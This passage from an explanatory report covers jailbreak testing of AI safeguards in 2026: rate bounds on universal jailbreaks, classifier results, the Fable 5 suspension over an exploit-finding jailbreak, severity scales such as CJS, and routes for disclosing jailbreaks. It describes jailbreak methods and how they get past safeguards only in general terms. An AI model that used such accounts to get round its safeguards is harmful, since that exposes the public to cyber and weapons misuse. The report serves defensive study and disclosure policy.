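A simple model helps to compare these results. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in N hours is

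e^(−λN).

The chance of seeing no successes falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3, so a test of N hours with no successes gives an upper limit of 3/N on the rate λ. For 3,000 hours, the limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours, a rate well below that limit. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours was thus compatible with somebody finding one soon afterwards, even if the defence had stayed the same.

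The limit applies only to similar people working under similar conditions. An amateur may achieve far less in an hour than an expert, and AISI's expert needed only a little over seven hours for the harder of its two systems. People may also duplicate each other's work. If 100 people each spend five hours trying the same well-known ideas, they spend 500 hours in total but test little more than one person could in five. The 183 participants averaged about 16 hours each, so many may have stopped before they had anything new to try. Those who doubted they would win the main reward had good reason to stop.

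The definition of success matters as much as the hours. A method that got answers to nine of Anthropic's ten questions would have failed Anthropic's test but met FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold. Davies says his team worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, found and reported a number of attacks, and helped to fix them. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, since the attackers, the versions and the standard of success may all have differed.

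*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. By the same calculation, the upper limit on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. This limit is weaker than the prototype's only because the test was shorter, and it can't show that the successor is harder to break.

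The clearer advance is that the successor wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would mean about 500 wrong refusals in a million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 extra ones for the earlier practical version. A developer can make almost any filter hard to get past by having it refuse more, so the number of hours without a jailbreak means little without the same version's refusal rate.

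*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reports an automated method that can develop universal jailbreaks against systems of this kind. But the method triggers many flags, which a provider monitoring groups of requests could notice.

### Newer models

FAR.AI's July results don't cover models released since September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that one of these, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. FAR.AI's method could not confirm any such improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored zero. Measuring how many hours experts need to jailbreak each model could confirm it, but no post on AISI's blog from September to late November 2026 announces such a test of a newer model.

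In December, AISI published costs for a different task, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each broke into a simulated company network without human help. The median computing charges were $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so these figures don't include the cost of getting past them. Someone using the public version would first have to find a jailbreak that lasted through many hours of work.

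Gray Swan, a security company that also tests models privately for developers, launched a public tracker of AI risks in the same month. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in the company's tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This result is consistent with AISI's and Cisco's findings when attackers could persist, but it doesn't show how many hours or dollars a universal jailbreak would take.

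## How severity is decided and findings are disclosed

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating severity.

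### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

The earliest detailed account is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the day of the order. Anthropic complained that the government had not specified the security concern in its letter and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models on such grounds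 would halt new releases across the industry.

The government's public account is much less detailed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS still considered the severity contested two weeks after the order. The partner was apparently Amazon, which called Washington just before the letter was sent, according to press reports relayed in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

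On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed Amazon's role and disclosed that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

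The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) interpreted the announcement as an attempt to avoid similar delays in future. Anthropic presented the promises as its own, so it is unclear which of them the government had demanded.

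Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgment, relayed by the company that built the safeguards, is about them as a whole and doesn't show how serious Amazon's finding was.

### Failure, breadth, uplift and repeatability

The dispute combined questions about whether the safeguard had failed, how broadly, what an attacker gained from the failure, and whether someone could repeat it.

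Whether the safeguard failed depends on what Anthropic meant it to block. The company sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, Amazon's technique got only into this margin. That is a minor failure, but still a failure, because Fable 5 answered requests that the classifiers should have stopped. The exploit code is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had described Amazon's technique as involving only routine defensive work, but in a more detailed description of its safeguards, published in early July, it put exploit development in a high-risk category that the classifiers should block.

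On breadth, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts, and FAR.AI's search in July found none either. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't describe this jailbreak as universal, so its account doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim.

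What a failure adds to an attacker's existing options is its counterfactual uplift. For a particular attacker and task, it can be written as

U = P(success | existing tools and jailbroken model) − P(success | existing tools).

An attacker who would succeed 40 per cent of the time with existing tools and 45 per cent with the jailbroken model gains five percentage points. As long as those two figures hold, the gain is the same whether the jailbreak's attack success rate is 50 or 100 per cent.

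Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was a rough test of uplift. If those models give the same answers without a jailbreak, the jailbroken answers add almost nothing. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to its most capable system, but the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and a test on easy flaws would not reveal such abilities. On a different program, the same technique might have led Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model could find. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts or hints the other models had, which matters because confirming a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

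Anthropic gave no success rate for the technique before the new classifier, so it is also unclear how reliably the jailbreak could be repeated. Even if only 1 per cent of attempts now get through, an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed, though Anthropic added that the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a reworded version might do better. A year earlier, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had recommended that people who report flaws in a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

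### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

With its July description of the safeguards, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and related misuse, and rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
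| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works across many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

Raters add the four scores and convert the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

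Anthropic doesn't derive the addition rule, but calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which suggests a justification. Suppose a jailbreak's danger is roughly the product of its capability gain G, breadth B, ease of use E and discoverability D. Then

log(G × B × E × D) = log G + log B + log E + log D,

and adding scores makes sense if each score is roughly a logarithm. If G is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factors are. The draft has a corresponding rule, under which a score of zero for capability gain ends the rating at CJS-0.

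Suppose a researcher spends months on a jailbreak that gets a model to find one severe flaw in widely used software, which no existing tool can find. The researcher reports it confidentially. Capability gain would score 4, the maximum, while breadth and discoverability would both score 0. If ease of weaponization scored 1, the total would be 5. If someone then published the jailbreak, discoverability would rise to its maximum and increase the total, even though the model had not changed. Once ordinary scanners could find the flaw, capability gain would fall to 0 and the rating would fall to CJS-0.

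A sum can understate the danger of a narrow but severe jailbreak. The draft therefore lets raters raise the calculated level but not lower it. One stated reason for raising it is a new critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples at the extremes include a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a textbook attack from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

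On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because other models could do the same. If the technique could have unlocked abilities those models lacked, the capability gain would not be zero. The scale clarifies what each side would need to show, but settling the dispute would take better evidence. Capability gain is a sensible criterion, although Anthropic designed the scale soon after arguing that this finding was minor. CNAS had independently proposed an equivalent axis a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. CNAS also proposed rating depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself.

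Measuring uplift against other models can understate severity. If two models have the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, a jailbreak of either one adds little to what the other already offers, so each developer could rate its own failure as minor. To prevent this, raters would have to exclude from the baseline anything that other models provide only when jailbroken.

Some scores ignore uplift altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an organisation that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, gives this formula:

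score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30T + 0.30F).

V and M are the shares of vendors and models affected, T is the share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted, and F is the average fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every vendor, model and subject would score 10, even if all the answers were already publicly available. The score is useful for measuring how widely safeguards fail, but it doesn't measure how much danger the failure creates.

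After Anthropic published its draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework has four axes similar to those in Anthropic's draft, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can be. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

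Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws. Security teams have long used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the basic score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness, because a technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author has a stake in that outcome as a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, but the companies' conflict of interest is real.

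### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if findings reach someone who can rate them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a patchwork of routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and would benefit from better terms for doing so. The table shows the routes as of August 2026.

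| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Researchers the company accepts | Payment possible; a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids outside disclosure without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment or NDA; researchers may publish once they have coordinated timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies |
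| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No way to describe a method and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No stated process |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Free tool that passes reports to participating organisations |

Anthropic runs the cyber channel through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Researchers without an agreement may face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies.

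FLARE-AI is meant to let a researcher report a flaw once instead of separately to every affected company. According to the lay summary of *FLARE-AI*, the tool's developers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The tool also sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The university says the centre's staff review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

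MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. The tool has no way to make developers respond, though it can make reports easier to file.

### Reasons for secrecy

A working jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason for secrecy and would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They object that the bounty agreements go much further. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and neither company's agreement clearly lets a researcher warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

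Some details may also be worth keeping secret after a fix, because the developer may have blocked one wording of an idea that still works in another, or on another company's model. Publication raises a jailbreak's severity on the CJS scale. But permanent secrecy keeps other developers from learning about the weakness and fixing it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open policy on cyber to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, rather than to any difference in risk. The timing supports them, but the risks do differ, because a software company can fix a flaw after it is published and no similar fix exists for chemical weapon instructions. This justifies stricter secrecy about the instructions, but is a weaker reason to withhold a general description of how the jailbreak worked.

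Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, so at least some narrow techniques can be blocked quickly, though the classifier also raised more false alarms. A broader weakness may take much longer to fix, but the developer still needs to know about it.

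The two authors also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars had raised this concern in 2024. The evidence that this fear explains companies' silence is weak, because an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a time-limited embargo, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics. CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Such tests could have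 answered the questions about uplift and repeatability that Anthropic's account left open.

### Gaps in the public record

Keeping findings confidential also distorts the history of jailbreak methods. An author's statement is usually the best evidence that one method descends from another, but an NDA can prevent the author from making it. If one researcher submits a new technique to a bounty programme and another publishes the same idea a year later, the published version will look like the original. If the second researcher heard about the technique privately, readers of the public record will also mistake borrowing for independent discovery.

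A family tree drawn from published papers probably underrepresents the methods that work against the strongest safeguards. Bounties with NDAs cover some of the most dangerous subjects and target well-defended models, while academics can freely publish attacks on old open models. Amazon's technique is a partial example, because Anthropic has described it in only one sentence, which is too little to tell whether it descends from an earlier method.

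Secrecy also makes developers' claims about their own products harder to check. When a company reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, it has usually decided what counts as universal and whether each submission qualified. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to underrate severity, because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They don't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't measure it without seeing the rejected submissions.

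The clearinghouse's statistics on how many jailbreaks researchers report, how severe they are and how long fixes take would help people check these claims. They would add little to the history of methods, which requires at least a general description of each technique and its sources. CERT/CC can already issue public identifiers and notes for flaws it receives through FLARE-AI. A dated note could show that a technique existed by that date, even if the prompt stayed secret.
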